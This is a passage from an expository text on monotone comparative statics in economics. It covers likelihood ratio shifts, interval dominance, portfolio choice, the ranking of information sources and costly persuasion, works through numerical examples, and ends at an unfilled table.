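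The new probabilities q are a monotone likelihood ratio shift of the old ones p if q(s)/p(s) increases with s. In the example, this ratio is 0.2, 5 and 1, so the condition fails. Athey proved in 2002 that if payoffs have the single crossing property, a shift of this kind never lowers the best choice. For the proof, let D(s) be the gain from a higher choice in state s, and let r(s) = q(s)/p(s). Choose a number m between the values of r in the states where D is negative and those where it is positive. Then D(s)(r(s) − m) is never negative, and averaging over the old probabilities gives

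Σ q(s)D(s) = Σ p(s)r(s)D(s) ≥ m Σ p(s)D(s).

So if the higher choice was worthwhile before, it still is.

The condition is also necessary for the result to hold for every single-crossing payoff. In the example, the ratio falls from 5 to 1 between middling and strong demand. A project that loses 4 when demand is middling, gains 1 when it is strong and breaks even when it is weak has an expected gain of 0 before the news and −1.6 after it.

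If D(s) increases with s, so that the payoff has increasing differences in x and s, first-order stochastic dominance is enough. Moving probability to higher states can then only raise the average of D(s). The stronger assumption on payoffs allows a weaker one on beliefs. In an earlier working paper, *Comparative Statics Under Uncertainty*, Athey (1998) studies such trade-offs and looks for pairs of assumptions that are just strong enough together.

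Economists often state the likelihood ratio condition using log-supermodularity. A positive function g(s, t) is log-supermodular if its logarithm is supermodular, that is, if

g(s′, t′)g(s, t) ≥ g(s′, t)g(s, t′) for all s′ > s and t′ > t.

If g(s, t) is the probability of state s when the parameter is t, then g is log-supermodular exactly when each rise in t is a monotone likelihood ratio shift. Athey showed that single crossing survives averaging under such shifts, and Quah and Strulovici derive her result from signed-ratio monotonicity. Suppose the gain from a higher choice is negative in a low state and positive in a high state. As t rises, the low state becomes less likely relative to the high one, so the ratio of the probability-weighted loss to the probability-weighted gain falls.

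Log-supermodularity also determines when the logarithm trick still works after averaging. Suppose a seller must set a price before knowing whether the customers will be locals or tourists, with both equally likely. The parameter is the season, and the busy season is the higher value.

| Profit at the low price, then at the high price | Quiet season | Busy season |
|---|---|---|
| Locals | 10, 5 | 100, 60 |
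| Tourists | 10, 20 | 10, 21 |
| Average | 10, 12.5 | 55, 40.5 |

Log profit has increasing differences with either kind of customer, because in the busy season the ratio of profit at the high price to profit at the low price rises from 0.5 to 0.6 for locals and from 2 to 2.1 for tourists. But the price that maximises average profit falls from high to low, because the busy season greatly raises profits from locals, who favour the low price, so they count for more in the average. The average of a positive payoff is log-supermodular in the choice and the parameter if the payoff is log-supermodular in the choice, the parameter and the state together, but the payoff in this example is not.

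Athey's theorem assumes that we can rank the states on a single line. In auctions and other games, the state often has several components because it includes what every other player knows. In an example from Quah and Strulovici, the state has two components, each equal to 1 or 2. The decision-maker observes the first, and the second is equally likely to be 1 or 2 whatever the first is. The gain from a higher choice is −1 at (1, 1), −2 at (2, 1), 2 at (1, 2) and 1 at (2, 2). A rise in either component never turns a gain into a loss, but the expected gain falls from 0.5 to −0.5 when the observed component rises from 1 to 2. Quah and Strulovici's remedy is to require signed-ratio monotonicity across the components as well.

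### Payoffs that satisfy only interval dominance

The firm that chose a plant of size 10 for the small market and 12 for the large one may have to build before it knows which market it will face. Each unit of capacity between 10 and 12 loses 0.2 in the small market and earns 0.2 in the large one, so the firm builds 10 units if the probability of the large market is below one half and 12 if it is above one half. The plant size rises with the probability of the large market, although payoffs are not single crossing.

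Quah and Strulovici prove that if payoffs rise in the interval dominance order as the state rises, an upward monotone likelihood ratio shift in the state's distribution raises the expected payoff in the same order, so the best choices rise on every interval.

For the proof, suppose x″ is best on the interval from x′ to x″ under the old probabilities. Then, for any state c, the part of the expected gain from x′ to x″ that comes from c and the states above it is at least zero. If it were negative, let x̄ be the best choice on the interval in state c. By interval dominance, x̄ is at least as good as x′ in every state above c, and at least as good as x″ in every state below c. So x̄ would do at least as well as x″ below c and, like x′, strictly better on average from c upwards, which contradicts the assumption that x″ is best. The expected gains from each state correspond to the payments in the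 stopping problem, and the likelihood ratio corresponds to the growing discount weights, so the same rearrangement shows that the expected gain under the new probabilities is at least zero.

The theorem applies to a firm deciding when to launch a product before a rival does. Waiting raises its profit as long as the rival has not launched, but if the rival launches first, at date s, the firm gets a lower profit w(s). If the firm's beliefs about the rival's launch date shift later in the likelihood ratio order, it plans a later launch. If w rises with s, payoffs have the single crossing property and Athey's theorem is enough to prove this. Interval dominance gives the same conclusion for any w below the profit from launching at s.

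Michael Ormiston and Edward Schlee obtained a related result in 1993 by assuming, among other things, that the expected payoff has a single peak. The expected payoff can have several peaks even when the payoff in every state has only one. Choi and Smith (2017) show that a weighted sum of single-peaked functions has a single peak if the increasing part of each function is more risk-averse than the decreasing part of any of them. They also show that signed-ratio monotonicity is equivalent to total positivity of order two, a property Samuel Karlin had studied in the 1950s.

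### One safe and one risky asset

An investor with wealth 10 puts x into a risky asset and the rest into a safe one that returns the money unchanged. The risky asset earns s per unit, so final wealth is 10 + xs. A larger x is better when s is positive and worse when s is negative, so utility has the single crossing property in x and s whenever it is strictly increasing in wealth. By Athey's theorem, the investor never holds less of the risky asset after better news about s, in the likelihood ratio sense.

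Even if a risky asset's return improves in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance, a risk-averse investor may buy less of it. Suppose an investor with 10 in cash values each unit of wealth at 1 up to 12 and at 0.1 beyond that. If the asset loses 0.5 or earns 1 per unit with equal chances, each unit bought adds 0.25 to expected utility until wealth in the good state reaches 12, and subtracts 0.2 after that, so the investor buys 2 units. If the good return doubles to 2, a single unit is enough to reach 12, and the investor buys only 1. The likelihood ratio of the new return to the old is not increasing in this case, because the probability of earning 1 has fallen to zero while the probability of a loss is unchanged. If instead the good return stays at 1 and its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the ratio is increasing, and the investor puts all 10 into the risky asset.

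The same method shows that an investor who becomes more risk-averse does not increase their holding of the risky asset. By Pratt's theorem, the new utility function is φ(u), where φ is increasing and concave. For any x′ > x, let D(s) be the gain in u from investing x′ instead of x. The gain in φ(u) is m(s)D(s), where m(s) is the average slope of φ between the two levels of utility. Both levels rise with s, so m(s) falls as s rises. Greater risk aversion therefore affects the choice in the same way as bad news in the likelihood ratio sense.

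Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt showed in the 1960s that a more risk-averse investor puts less money into the risky asset, and that an investor with decreasing absolute risk aversion puts more into it as they get richer. *Risk Aversion and Portfolio Selection in a Continuous-Time Model* (2008) extends the comparison between investors to several risky assets and continuous trading. In its model, all investors hold the same fund of risky assets, and more risk-averse investors hold less of it.

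When risk aversion is itself random, raising it in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance does not always reduce risky investment. *Equilibrium Investment with Random Risk Aversion* (2025) gives a counterexample with a single stock in which risky investment increases, and finds that this reversal does not depend on one particular choice of numbers.

Whitmeyer (2025), in *Comparative Statics for the Subjective*, asks which changes to assets make every risk-averse investor more cautious, whatever their beliefs. Suppose a cautious fund pays 4 in a bad state and 6 in a good one, while a bold fund pays 1 or 10. If both become riskier, so that the cautious fund pays 3 or 7 and the bold one 0 or 11, any risk-averse investor who preferred the cautious fund still does. The cautious fund still pays 3 more in the bad state, but the investor is now poorer in that state and values the difference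 at least as much as before. The bold fund still pays 4 more in the good state, but the investor is now richer in that state and values the difference no more than before.

Whitmeyer's exact condition for two options requires the bold option not to improve in the bad state, the cautious option not to get worse in the good state, and an inequality between the ratios of the new advantages to the old ones. The original payments show why the first requirement is needed. Suppose the bold fund now pays 2 or 8 instead of 1 or 10, which lowers its average payment unless the bad state is quite likely. An investor who values each unit of wealth above 2 at 1 and each unit below 2 at 10, and who thinks the good state has a probability of 0.6, preferred the cautious fund before because the bold one risked a payment below 2. This investor now prefers the bold fund. With more than two options, it is sufficient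 that every pair satisfies the condition, and a slightly weaker condition is necessary.

### When better news strictly raises the choice

A likelihood ratio that only weakly increases may leave the investor's choice unchanged. *Strictly Speaking* (Orrillo, 2026) separates two stronger conclusions that economists often draw together. The first is strict single crossing, which means that if the expected gain from a higher choice is at least zero at some parameter value, it is strictly positive at every higher value. The second is that wherever the expected gain is zero, its slope in the parameter is strictly positive.

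Orrillo proves that strict single crossing holds for every single crossing gain (apart from gains that are zero in almost every state) exactly when the likelihood ratios are strictly increasing. A positive slope requires the stronger condition that the score (the derivative of the log density with respect to the parameter) is strictly increasing in the state.

A two-state version of one of Orrillo's examples shows the difference. Suppose a higher choice loses 1 in the low state and gains 1 in the high state, and the odds of the high state are e^(t³). These odds strictly increase with t, so the expected gain is negative for t < 0, zero at t = 0 and positive for t > 0. Near t = 0 the expected gain is approximately t³/2, so its slope there is zero. If t is news about the risky asset, an investor with smooth, strictly concave utility and a holding strictly between the limits buys strictly more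 whenever t rises. But the derivative of the holding with respect to t is zero at t = 0, so the calculus formula would predict no response there.

The distinction affects a published result on auctions in which bidders offer securities, such as debt or a share of a project's payoff, instead of cash. In 2005, Peter DeMarzo, Ilan Kremer and Andrzej Skrzypacz ranked types of security by the seller's revenue. One of their lemmas uses strictly increasing likelihood ratios to conclude that the expected payments on two securities have different slopes where the payments are equal. Orrillo gives a counterexample that satisfies all their assumptions. The revenue ranking still holds in second-price auctions, where it needs only strict single crossing. For first-price auctions, Orrillo proves it with a different argument and an extra regularity condition on the set of securities.

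## The value of information when higher signals call for higher actions

People choosing under uncertainty can often decide how well informed to be, for example by commissioning a survey or running a test. The value of a signal depends on the choices it leads to.

Consider again the firm that must build a plant of size 10 or 12 before it knows whether its market is small or large. The larger plant earns 0.4 more in the large market and 0.4 less in the small one. More generally, suppose that acting pays s in one state and −s in an equally likely other state, and that not acting pays 0. The decision-maker sees a signal that is correct with probability q, which is at least ½, and acts only when the signal is favourable. This happens half the time, and acting then gains s with probability q and loses s otherwise. The signal is therefore worth

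½(qs − (1 − q)s) = s(q − ½).

The signal is worth 0.1s when q = 0.6 and 0.3s when q = 0.8, where s is the stakes. The firm's stakes are 0.4, so the two signals are worth 0.04 and 0.12 to it.

When there are two states and a single number measures a signal's accuracy, everybody agrees on which of two signals is better, but with more states, two people may rank them differently.

### Blackwell's ranking

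An experiment is a rule that gives the probability of each signal in each state. In the early 1950s, David Blackwell called experiment G a garbling of experiment F if adding noise to F's signals produces G's signals, where the noise does not depend on the state. For example, replacing two-thirds of the signals from a source with q = 0.8 by coin tosses gives a source with q = 0.6. Blackwell proved that F is worth at least as much as G in every decision problem, whatever the prior beliefs, if and only if G is a garbling of F.

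If G is a garbling of F, then F is at least as good in every decision problem, because its owner can add the noise and then do whatever the owner of G would have done. To prove the converse, one has to construct, for any G that is not a garbling of F, a decision problem in which G is strictly better.

Kim (2023) gives an example in *Comparing information in general monotone decision problems* that shows the requirement is hard to meet. Suppose demand has four equally likely levels, and a firm can buy one of two surveys. The table gives the chance of a high result at each level of demand.

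| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey A | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Survey B | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

To imitate B, the owner of A would have to turn a low result into a high one with probability 1/6, to match level 1, and keep a high result with probability 2/3, to match level 4. At level 2 this would give a high result with probability 5/12, but B gives one with probability 1/3, so B is not a garbling of A.

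B is better than A in the following problem. Someone earns 1 for correctly predicting whether demand will be at a middle level (2 or 3) or an extreme one (1 or 4). After either result from A, the two are equally likely, so A is useless here. With B, a middle level has probability 8/15 after a low result and 4/9 after a high one, so predicting "middle" after a low result and "extreme" after a high one is right 13/24 of the time.

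### What monotone choice adds

The gain from predicting "middle" instead of "extreme" is −1, 1, 1 and −1 at the four levels. It changes sign twice, so the payoff does not have the single crossing property, whichever way the two predictions are ordered. Blackwell's ranking leaves A and B unranked because of problems like this one.

Now suppose the firm must decide whether to build a larger plant, which is better only if demand is high enough. If an owner of B builds it after every high result, the probabilities of building at the four demand levels are 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. An owner of A can build it after two-thirds of the high results, chosen at random, and never after a low one, which gives probabilities 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. The two owners then differ only at level 1, where the owner of A never builds. That is an advantage if the larger plant loses money at level 1. If it makes money there,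 it makes money at every other level too, and both owners build it whatever the survey shows. So A is worth at least as much as B to every such firm.

Erich Lehmann found a general ranking of this kind in 1988. Let G(z | i) be the probability that experiment G produces a signal of at most z in state i, and define H(z | i) in the same way. For each z and i, let T(z, i) be the signal that has the same rank under H as z has under G in that state, so that

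H(T(z, i) | i) = G(z | i).

H is more accurate than G if T(z, i) increases with i for every z.

Suppose two gauges show the state plus an error, and the precise gauge's errors are half the size of the crude one's. A crude reading of z in state i has an error of z − i, so the matching precise reading is i + (z − i)/2 = (z + i)/2. This increases with i, so the precise gauge is more accurate in Lehmann's sense. Adding noise to the precise reading does not always reproduce the crude gauge's errors, and Lehmann used experiments of this type to point out the limits of Blackwell's ranking.

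### Why a more accurate signal is worth more

Quah and Strulovici prove that if H is more accurate than G, then H is worth at least as much as G to every decision-maker whose payoffs rise in the interval dominance order with the state. The result holds for any prior, but assumes that a higher signal from G shifts beliefs upwards in the likelihood ratio sense.

Their proof starts from the result that such a shift never lowers the best choice, so the owner of G has a best rule that increases with the signal. The next step is to find a rule for the owner of H that does at least as well.

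Suppose the precise gauge reads 11. The crude reading of the same rank is 12 if demand is 10, and 10 if demand is 12. In general, T(z, i) increases with both z and i, so for a given signal from H, the matching signal from G falls as the state rises. Someone who follows G with an increasing rule therefore takes a lower action in a higher state, even though higher states call for higher actions.

The owner of H can always find one action that does at least as well in every state as the actions the owner of the other signal takes. Let demand be 10 in the small market and 12 in the large one, as in the capacity example, and suppose the owner of the crude gauge builds a plant of size 20 after a reading of 12 and one of size 6 after a reading of 10. When the precise gauge reads 11, the owner of the crude gauge builds 20 in the small market, for a profit of 4, and 6 in the large market, for a profit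 of 1.2. The owner of the precise gauge instead builds the size between 6 and 20 that is best for the small market, which is 10. In the small market, size 10 earns 6, which is at least as much as size 20 earns because 10 is the best size in that range. In the large market, size 10 earns 2. This is at least as much as size 6 earns because 10 is the best choice from 6 to 10 in the small market, and interval dominance implies that 10 is also at least as good as 6 in the higher state.

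If there is a third, higher state in which the owner of G would choose an even lower action, the owner of H repeats the step. Among the actions from that lower one up to the choice already found, the owner of H now picks the best for the middle state. Interval dominance ensures that this new choice is at least as good as the lower action in the third state, and that moving to it from the previous choice does not lower the payoff in the first.

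In each state, the owner of H therefore gets at least as high a payoff as the owner of G does at the matching signal. Averaging over signals and then over states completes the proof, whatever probabilities we give to the states.

Quah and Strulovici consider a manager who divides pooled savings between a safe and a risky asset on behalf of investors who differ in their risk aversion and in their beliefs about the return. With a more accurate signal, the manager can adopt a new investment rule that raises every investor's expected utility. The investment found for one investor works for all of them because they rank the possible investments the same way in each state.

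Accuracy is also necessary in problems with two states and two actions, where a different action is best in each state. If higher signals from H are better news in the likelihood ratio sense and H is not more accurate than G, then G is strictly better than H for some prior.

Fixing the prior does not help if every single-crossing payoff is allowed. Multiplying all payoffs in a state by a positive number leaves the signs of the gains unchanged, so the payoff is still single crossing. This multiplication affects choices in the same way as a change in the prior.

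### Choices that are not single numbers

The proof uses only two facts about the actions: the best action rises with the signal, and for every plan that takes lower actions in higher states, some fixed action is at least as good in every state. Kim assumes both facts, allows any partial order on the actions, and so extends the result to actions with many components.

In one application, a seller offers a menu of quantities and prices to a buyer of unknown type. If the seller thinks the buyer probably values the good highly, the seller offers smaller quantities to the low types. This makes the low types' options less tempting to a high type, who will then pay more. Kim therefore calls a menu higher if it offers every type a smaller quantity. With this order, both assumptions hold under standard conditions on the buyer's utility, so more accurate information about the buyer is worth more to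 the seller.

Kim also interprets Lehmann's order in terms of noise. We can get survey B from survey A by turning a third of the high results into low ones at every level of demand, and a sixth of the low results into high ones at level 1 only. Blackwell's order does not allow this noise, because it depends on the state. But it depends on the state in a harmful way, by making high results more likely when demand is lowest. If higher signals from F are better news in the likelihood ratio sense, then F is more accurate than G exactly when we can get G from F by adding noise that tends to be higher in lower states.

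### Supermodular payoffs and a known prior

We can rank more signals if we know more about payoffs. Athey and Levin (2001), in *The Value of Information in Monotone Decision Problems*, study payoffs that are supermodular in the action and the state, a stronger assumption than single crossing. They also take the prior as given. For example, an employer might know the distribution of ability among applicants.

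Their ranking compares what someone would believe if they knew only that a signal's value was in some top fraction, such as the top 30%. One signal is better than another if this belief is higher, in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance, for every such fraction. Economists call this the supermodular order.

Suppose someone using the worse signal takes action 1 after signals in the bottom half, switches to 2 in the top half, and switches to 3 in the top tenth. The expected payoff is that of always taking action 1, plus the gain from 1 to 2 over the top half of signals, plus the gain from 2 to 3 over the top tenth. Someone with the better signal can use the same fractions. Both gains increase with the state, and the better signal gives higher beliefs over each top fraction, so each term is at least as large. The ranking is also necessary. If it fails for some fraction, the supposedly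 better signal is worse in some supermodular problem with two actions.

In an example from the paper, demand has three equally likely levels, and the chance of a high result is as follows.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey C | 1/4 | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| Survey D | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Suppose a firm expands after a high result and gains r₁, r₂ and r₃ from expanding at the three levels of demand. Its expected gain with D minus its expected gain with C is (r₃ − r₂)/24, so D is better for every firm whose gains increase with demand. But a firm with gains of −2, 1.5 and 1, which are also single crossing, does better with C, so Lehmann's order does not rank the two surveys.

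The prior matters here too. If level 3 is almost impossible, C is better even for firms whose gains increase with demand, because it better separates level 1 from level 2. Athey and Levin show that requiring D to be better for all supermodular payoffs and all priors gives Lehmann's order again.

Mekonnen and Leal Vizcaíno (2020), in *Bayesian Comparative Statics*, note that for signals that shift beliefs upwards, Blackwell's ranking implies Lehmann's, which implies the supermodular order, and that all three coincide when there are only two states.

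### Who buys more information

In the case with stakes s, each extra unit of accuracy is worth s at every q. Suppose accuracy q costs cK(q), where K is increasing and c is the unit cost. The net payoff s(q − ½) − cK(q) has increasing differences in q and s, and decreasing differences in q and c. By Topkis's theorem, the best accuracy rises with the stakes and falls with the unit cost, whatever the shape of K. For example, if K(q) = (q − ½)², the best accuracy is ½ + s/(2c), up to the limit of 1. With c = 1, it is 0.7 for stakes of 0.4 and 0.8 for stakes of 0.6. If c doubles, the best accuracy at stakes of 0.4 falls to 0.6.

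Athey and Levin compare any two decision-makers by subtracting the second person's payoff from the first's for each signal and state, when each makes their own best choice. If this gap has increasing differences in the signal and the state, a small improvement in the signal is worth more to the first person, who therefore buys at least as good a signal when both face the same cost.

Athey and Levin apply this to a monopolist and a planner who do not know the cost of production. Suppose the price is 10 minus output, and the unit cost is 2 or 6 with equal chances. Without information, the planner produces 6 units, for an expected surplus of 18, and the monopolist produces 3, for an expected profit of 9. If they learn the cost, the planner produces 8 or 4 units and the monopolist 4 or 2. The averages rise to 20 and 10, so the information is worth 2 to the planner and 1 to the monopolist. The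 planner changes output more in response to news about costs because the demand curve is flatter than the monopolist's marginal revenue curve. Athey and Levin prove this for more general demand and cost curves, under conditions that include marginal surplus being convex in output.

The condition is hard to check in general because it involves both people's best choices. Athey and Levin regard this as partly unavoidable, because a change in preferences changes both how strongly a person responds to news and how much they mind the risk that remains.

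### Better information spreads out choices

The planner produces 6 units without information and either 8 or 4 with it, so the choices spread out but their average stays the same. Mekonnen and Leal Vizcaíno ask when better information spreads out choices and how it affects the average.

Suppose the payoff from action a in state θ is θa minus a cost that depends on a. At the best action, the marginal cost equals the expected value of θ. If the marginal cost is √a and θ is 1 or 3 with equal chances, an uninformed person chooses 4, and an informed one chooses 1 or 9, which is 5 on average. If the marginal cost is a² and θ is 1 or 9, again with equal chances, an uninformed person chooses about 2.24, and an informed one chooses 1 or 3, which is 2 on average.

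Suppose the payoff is supermodular and strictly concave in the action. If the marginal payoff is convex in the action and the complementarity between action and state gets stronger as the action rises, a better signal, as ranked by the supermodular order, spreads actions out and raises their average. If the marginal payoff is concave and the complementarity gets weaker, a better signal still spreads actions out but lowers their average. Mekonnen and Leal Vizcaíno show that no weaker ranking of signals would give either conclusion for all payoffs that meet its conditions.

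The result extends to games with strategic complements. If one player gets a better signal, that player's actions spread out. The other players want to match high actions with high ones, so their actions spread out too.

### Buying information in a game

In Amir and Lazzati's (2016) *Endogenous information acquisition in Bayesian games with strategic complementarities*, players buy signals about a common state before they act. They do not see how much the others buy, so buying a better signal does not provoke a response, and the signal cannot hurt the buyer. Amir and Lazzati show that a signal's value rises with its quality, as ranked by the supermodular order. They do not use Lehmann's order because a player has to average over what the others may have observed, and averaging may not preserve single crossing.

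Amir and Lazzati's main result is that every player in a game buys either the best signal or the worst when quality raises informativeness at a constant or increasing rate and cost is proportional to quality. The same happens when a planner or a monopolist buys information about costs. Suppose a signal equals the true state with probability ρ and is otherwise an unrelated draw from the same distribution. The signal is worth 2ρ² to the planner and ρ² to the monopolist. Each increase in ρ is worth more than the one before, so at a constant price per unit of ρ, each buys either perfect information or none. At a price of 1.5, the planner buys perfect information and the monopolist buys none.

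For example, two firms each decide how much to expand or cut their capacity. Firm 1's payoff from a change of a is (θ + b/2)a − a²/2, where b is the other firm's change and θ is 1 or −1 with equal chances. Firm 2's payoff has the same form. If the other firm does not know θ, it makes no change, and learning θ is worth ½. If both firms know θ, each changes its capacity by 2θ and earns 2, while a firm that had not learned θ would earn 0, so learning θ is worth 2. If the price of learning θ is 1, there is one equilibrium in which both firms buy the information and another in which neither does.

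Amir and Lazzati call their assumption on the rate restrictive because it rules out diminishing returns in informativeness. A cost that rises steeply with quality can also lead players to buy an intermediate signal, as in the example with K(q) = (q − ½)². If rivals can see the purchase, they will adjust their actions, which may help or harm the buyer.

### Choosing among sources

A firm may have several information sources and consult one only after it knows which decision it faces. In *Complementary Information Sources* (September 2026), Wang asks when access to a set of sources is worth at least as much as a single benchmark source in every decision problem.

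Suppose a decision maker can choose between two information sources after seeing the decision problem. Wang gives the condition under which this choice is worth at least as much as a benchmark source in every problem, with no restriction on the problems. The condition is that some fixed lottery over the two sources, with the chosen source revealed, ranks at least as high as the benchmark in Blackwell's sense, and it is both necessary and sufficient. For example, suppose there are three states, and one specialist reveals whether the state is the first while another reveals whether it is the third. The benchmark uses one of the two specialists, picked by a coin toss, and reveals which one. Neither specialist is better than the benchmark in every problem, but choosing between them after seeing the problem is always at least as good as using the benchmark.

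Wang then looks for the same result with single-crossing payoffs and Lehmann's order, and finds two obstacles. One is that signals from different sources may not be comparable. Suppose the chance of a high signal in three states is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for one source and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 for the other. For each source, a high signal is better news than a low one. But compared with a high signal from the first source, a high signal from the second favours state 2 over state 1 more strongly and state 3 over state 2 less strongly. The signals from a lottery over the two sources therefore can't all be ranked from bad news to good, and Lehmann's order requires such a ranking.

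Wang removes this obstacle by considering only sets of sources whose signals we can rank together. The other obstacle remains. In an example with four equally likely states, the chances of a high signal in the four states are 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 for specialist 1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 for specialist 2, and 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for the benchmark. In every problem with single-crossing payoffs, at least one specialist is as good as the benchmark. Two such problems are whether to take a project that gains −6, 6, 1 and 1 in the four states, and whether to take one that gains −1, −1, −6 and 6.

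| Value of the source | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| First project | 0.725 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Second project | 0 | 0.225 | 0.15 |
| Average of the two | 0.3625 | 0.3625 | 0.4 |

A lottery over the specialists matches the benchmark on the first project only if it picks specialist 1 at least two-thirds of the time, and on the second only if it picks specialist 1 at most one-third of the time, so no fixed lottery matches the benchmark on both. Wang shows that replacing Lehmann's order with some other ranking of pairs of experiments would not solve the problem.

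The difference arises because, when any payoff is allowed, two decisions together form another decision problem, so a set of sources that passes every test must also pass the combined ones. Two decisions with single-crossing payoffs do not generally combine into a single decision of the same kind. If one source has to serve a whole bundle of decisions, as when a firm signs a contract with one data provider, the combined tests apply again, and Wang proves that Lehmann's order is then the exact criterion. In the example, a firm that faces both projects and can consult only one source does better with the benchmark.

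## Choosing how much to learn or reveal: information policies as the choice

In the last section, buyers of information chose a level of accuracy or picked from a few sources. Some people can design the signal itself. For example, a drug company plans a trial before anyone knows the result, and a manager decides which questions to include in a market study. If one party designs the signal and another acts on it, economists call the problem persuasion, and Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced the standard model of it in 2011. If the same person pays to learn and then acts, the problem is costly information acquisition. In both cases the choice is an information policy, and we can ask whether the best policy becomes less informative when information becomes more expensive.

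### Distributions of beliefs

Suppose the state is either high or low, and let p be the probability that it is high. A signal moves p from its prior to a posterior, and the posteriors average to the prior. Conversely, any distribution of posteriors with that average comes from some signal, so choosing a signal amounts to choosing such a distribution. With a prior of ½, for example, a signal that is correct 80% of the time leads to a posterior of 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chances. When two signals have two posteriors each, one is more informative than the other if its posteriors are at least as far from the prior on both sides. So {0.2, 0.8} is more informative than {0.3, 0.8}, but {0.2, 0.8} and {0.3, 0.9} are not comparable.

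Let g(p) be the payoff at posterior p, after subtracting any cost of information. The average payoff from a policy with posteriors a and b is the height, at the prior, of the line segment joining the points on the graph of g at a and b. The best policy therefore uses the segment that is highest at the prior. Repeating this for every prior gives the smallest concave function that is nowhere below g, so economists call the method concavification. If that function equals g at the prior, it is best to provide no information.

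The best chord lies on a supporting line, a straight line that is nowhere below g and equals the best attainable payoff at the prior. This line touches g at every posterior of a best policy, because if it were above g at one of them, the average payoff would be below the line's height at the prior.

### Decreasing differences without a useful shape condition

Suppose a posterior of p costs kκ(p), where κ is a convex function and k is the unit cost. Take any policy and a more informative one. Because κ is convex, its average is at least as high under the more informative policy. Raising k to k′ therefore changes the gain from switching to that policy by

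−(k′ − k) × (average κ under the more informative policy − average κ under the other),

which is never positive. So the payoff has decreasing differences in informativeness and k, whatever the benefit of each posterior. Ozbek (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management*, gives this short proof.

Topkis's theorem also requires supermodularity when some choices are not comparable, and this condition usually fails. For example, suppose the prior is ½, the payoff is 1 if the posterior reaches 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and the cost is k times the squared distance of the posterior from ½, with k = 1. Consider the policies {0.2, 0.8} and {0.3, 0.9}. Their meet is {0.3, 0.8}. Their join, the least informative policy that is more informative than both, has posteriors 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 with probabilities 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3.

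| Policy | Chance of reaching 0.8 | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0.3, 0.8} | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| {0.2, 0.8} | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| {0.3, 0.9} | 0.333 | 0.08 | 0.253 |
| {0.2, 0.6, 0.9} | 0.333 | 0.1 | 0.233 |

Moving from the meet to {0.2, 0.8} splits some of the probability at 0.3 between 0.2 and 0.8, which makes success more likely. Moving from {0.3, 0.9} to the join splits the probability at 0.3 between 0.2 and 0.6, which costs more and gains nothing, because 0.6 is too low to earn the payoff. Quasi-supermodularity therefore fails. Quah and Strulovici's weaker version fails too, since {0.2, 0.8} is the best of the policies between the meet and {0.2, 0.8}. Curello and Sinander prove that this weaker version holds for every prior only if the payoff is concave or convex in the posterior. These cases are trivial, because the best policy is always no information if the payoff is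 concave and full information if it is convex.

### Ozbek's chain of policies

Ozbek studies a principal, such as a regulator, who leaves a choice between two actions to an agent, such as a firm. The agent needs stronger evidence than the principal does to take the action the principal prefers. The principal can pay for information about the state and, after seeing the posterior, for "bias management", such as training or internal controls, which lowers the agent's threshold. At each posterior the principal either does nothing or pays just enough to change the agent's action.

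To avoid needing the missing shape condition, Ozbek considers a chain of policies that differ only in how far they spread the two posteriors. The chain fixes one direction below the prior and one above it, and a number λ measures how far both posteriors move in those directions. Any two policies on the chain are comparable, so decreasing differences are enough for the set of best policies on the chain to fall in the strong set order when the unit cost of information rises. In the proof, Ozbek wrongly claims that comparing the smallest and largest best choices is enough to establish that order, as the sets {1, 3} and {2, 4} show. The result is still correct, because it follows directly from the theorem for one choice variable.

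In the example with the payoff at 0.8, let the chain contain the policies {½ − λ, ½ + λ}. The policy {0.2, 0.8} earns ½ − 0.09k. A smaller positive spread has a cost but no payoff, and a larger one costs more without succeeding more often. So {0.2, 0.8} is best until k reaches 50/9, where it ties with the no-information policy. Above 50/9, the no-information policy is best.

The chain reasonably describes a test whose precision someone can adjust, which is how Ozbek motivates it. But it is restrictive if that person can also choose how often good news arrives.

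### What the richness condition requires

Ozbek also asks when a lower cost of managing bias leads the principal to choose a more informative policy on the chain. This happens if the payoff gain from a lower cost is larger under more informative policies. For the converse, Ozbek adds a "richness" condition, which applies to any two policies on the chain and any two costs, with the more informative policy paired with the lower cost. There must be costs arbitrarily close to these two at which best policies are arbitrarily close to the corresponding policies.

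This condition is far more demanding than it sounds. Ozbek's proof assumes continuous payoffs, so the argmax correspondence has a closed graph, which means that a limit of best policies is itself best at the limiting cost. The condition therefore makes the less informative policy best at the higher cost and the more informative one best at the lower cost, for every such pair, including pairs in which the two policies are the same. So every policy on the chain must be best at every management cost, and the principal is always indifferent about how much information to buy. The converse is then true but trivial, because the set of best policies never changes.

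The converse for one choice variable works better here. It allows any function of the choice to be added to the payoff, and a bonus that depends only on the favourable posterior can add any function of λ, because the probability of that posterior is the same all along the chain. If cheaper management never reduces informativeness, whichever such bonus the principal receives, then the gain from cheaper management must increase with informativeness.

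In general, the amount of information the principal buys does not move in one direction as the cost of management rises. In one of Ozbek's numerical examples, the principal can choose any posteriors, the prior is ½, and the agent's threshold without management is 0.7. At a management cost of 0.9, the principal buys no information and pays to change the agent's action. At a cost of 2, the principal buys a signal with posteriors of about 0.45 and 0.59 and intervenes only after the higher one. At a cost of 4.05, the principal neither buys information nor intervenes. The principal buys information only at intermediate costs, when it is worth finding out whether to intervene.

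### Free choice with two states

Now let the decision-maker in the example choose any policy. The higher posterior is always 0.8, since going further costs more and earns nothing extra. Let d be the distance between the two posteriors. The chance of reaching 0.8 is 1 − 0.3/d, and the average squared distance from ½ is 0.3(d − 0.3), so the payoff is

1 − 0.3/d − 0.3k(d − 0.3).

This is highest at d = 1/√k, which puts the low posterior at 0.8 − 1/√k, or at 0 if that number is negative.

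| Unit cost k | Best symmetric policy | Best low posterior with free choice | Chance of reaching 0.8 with free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
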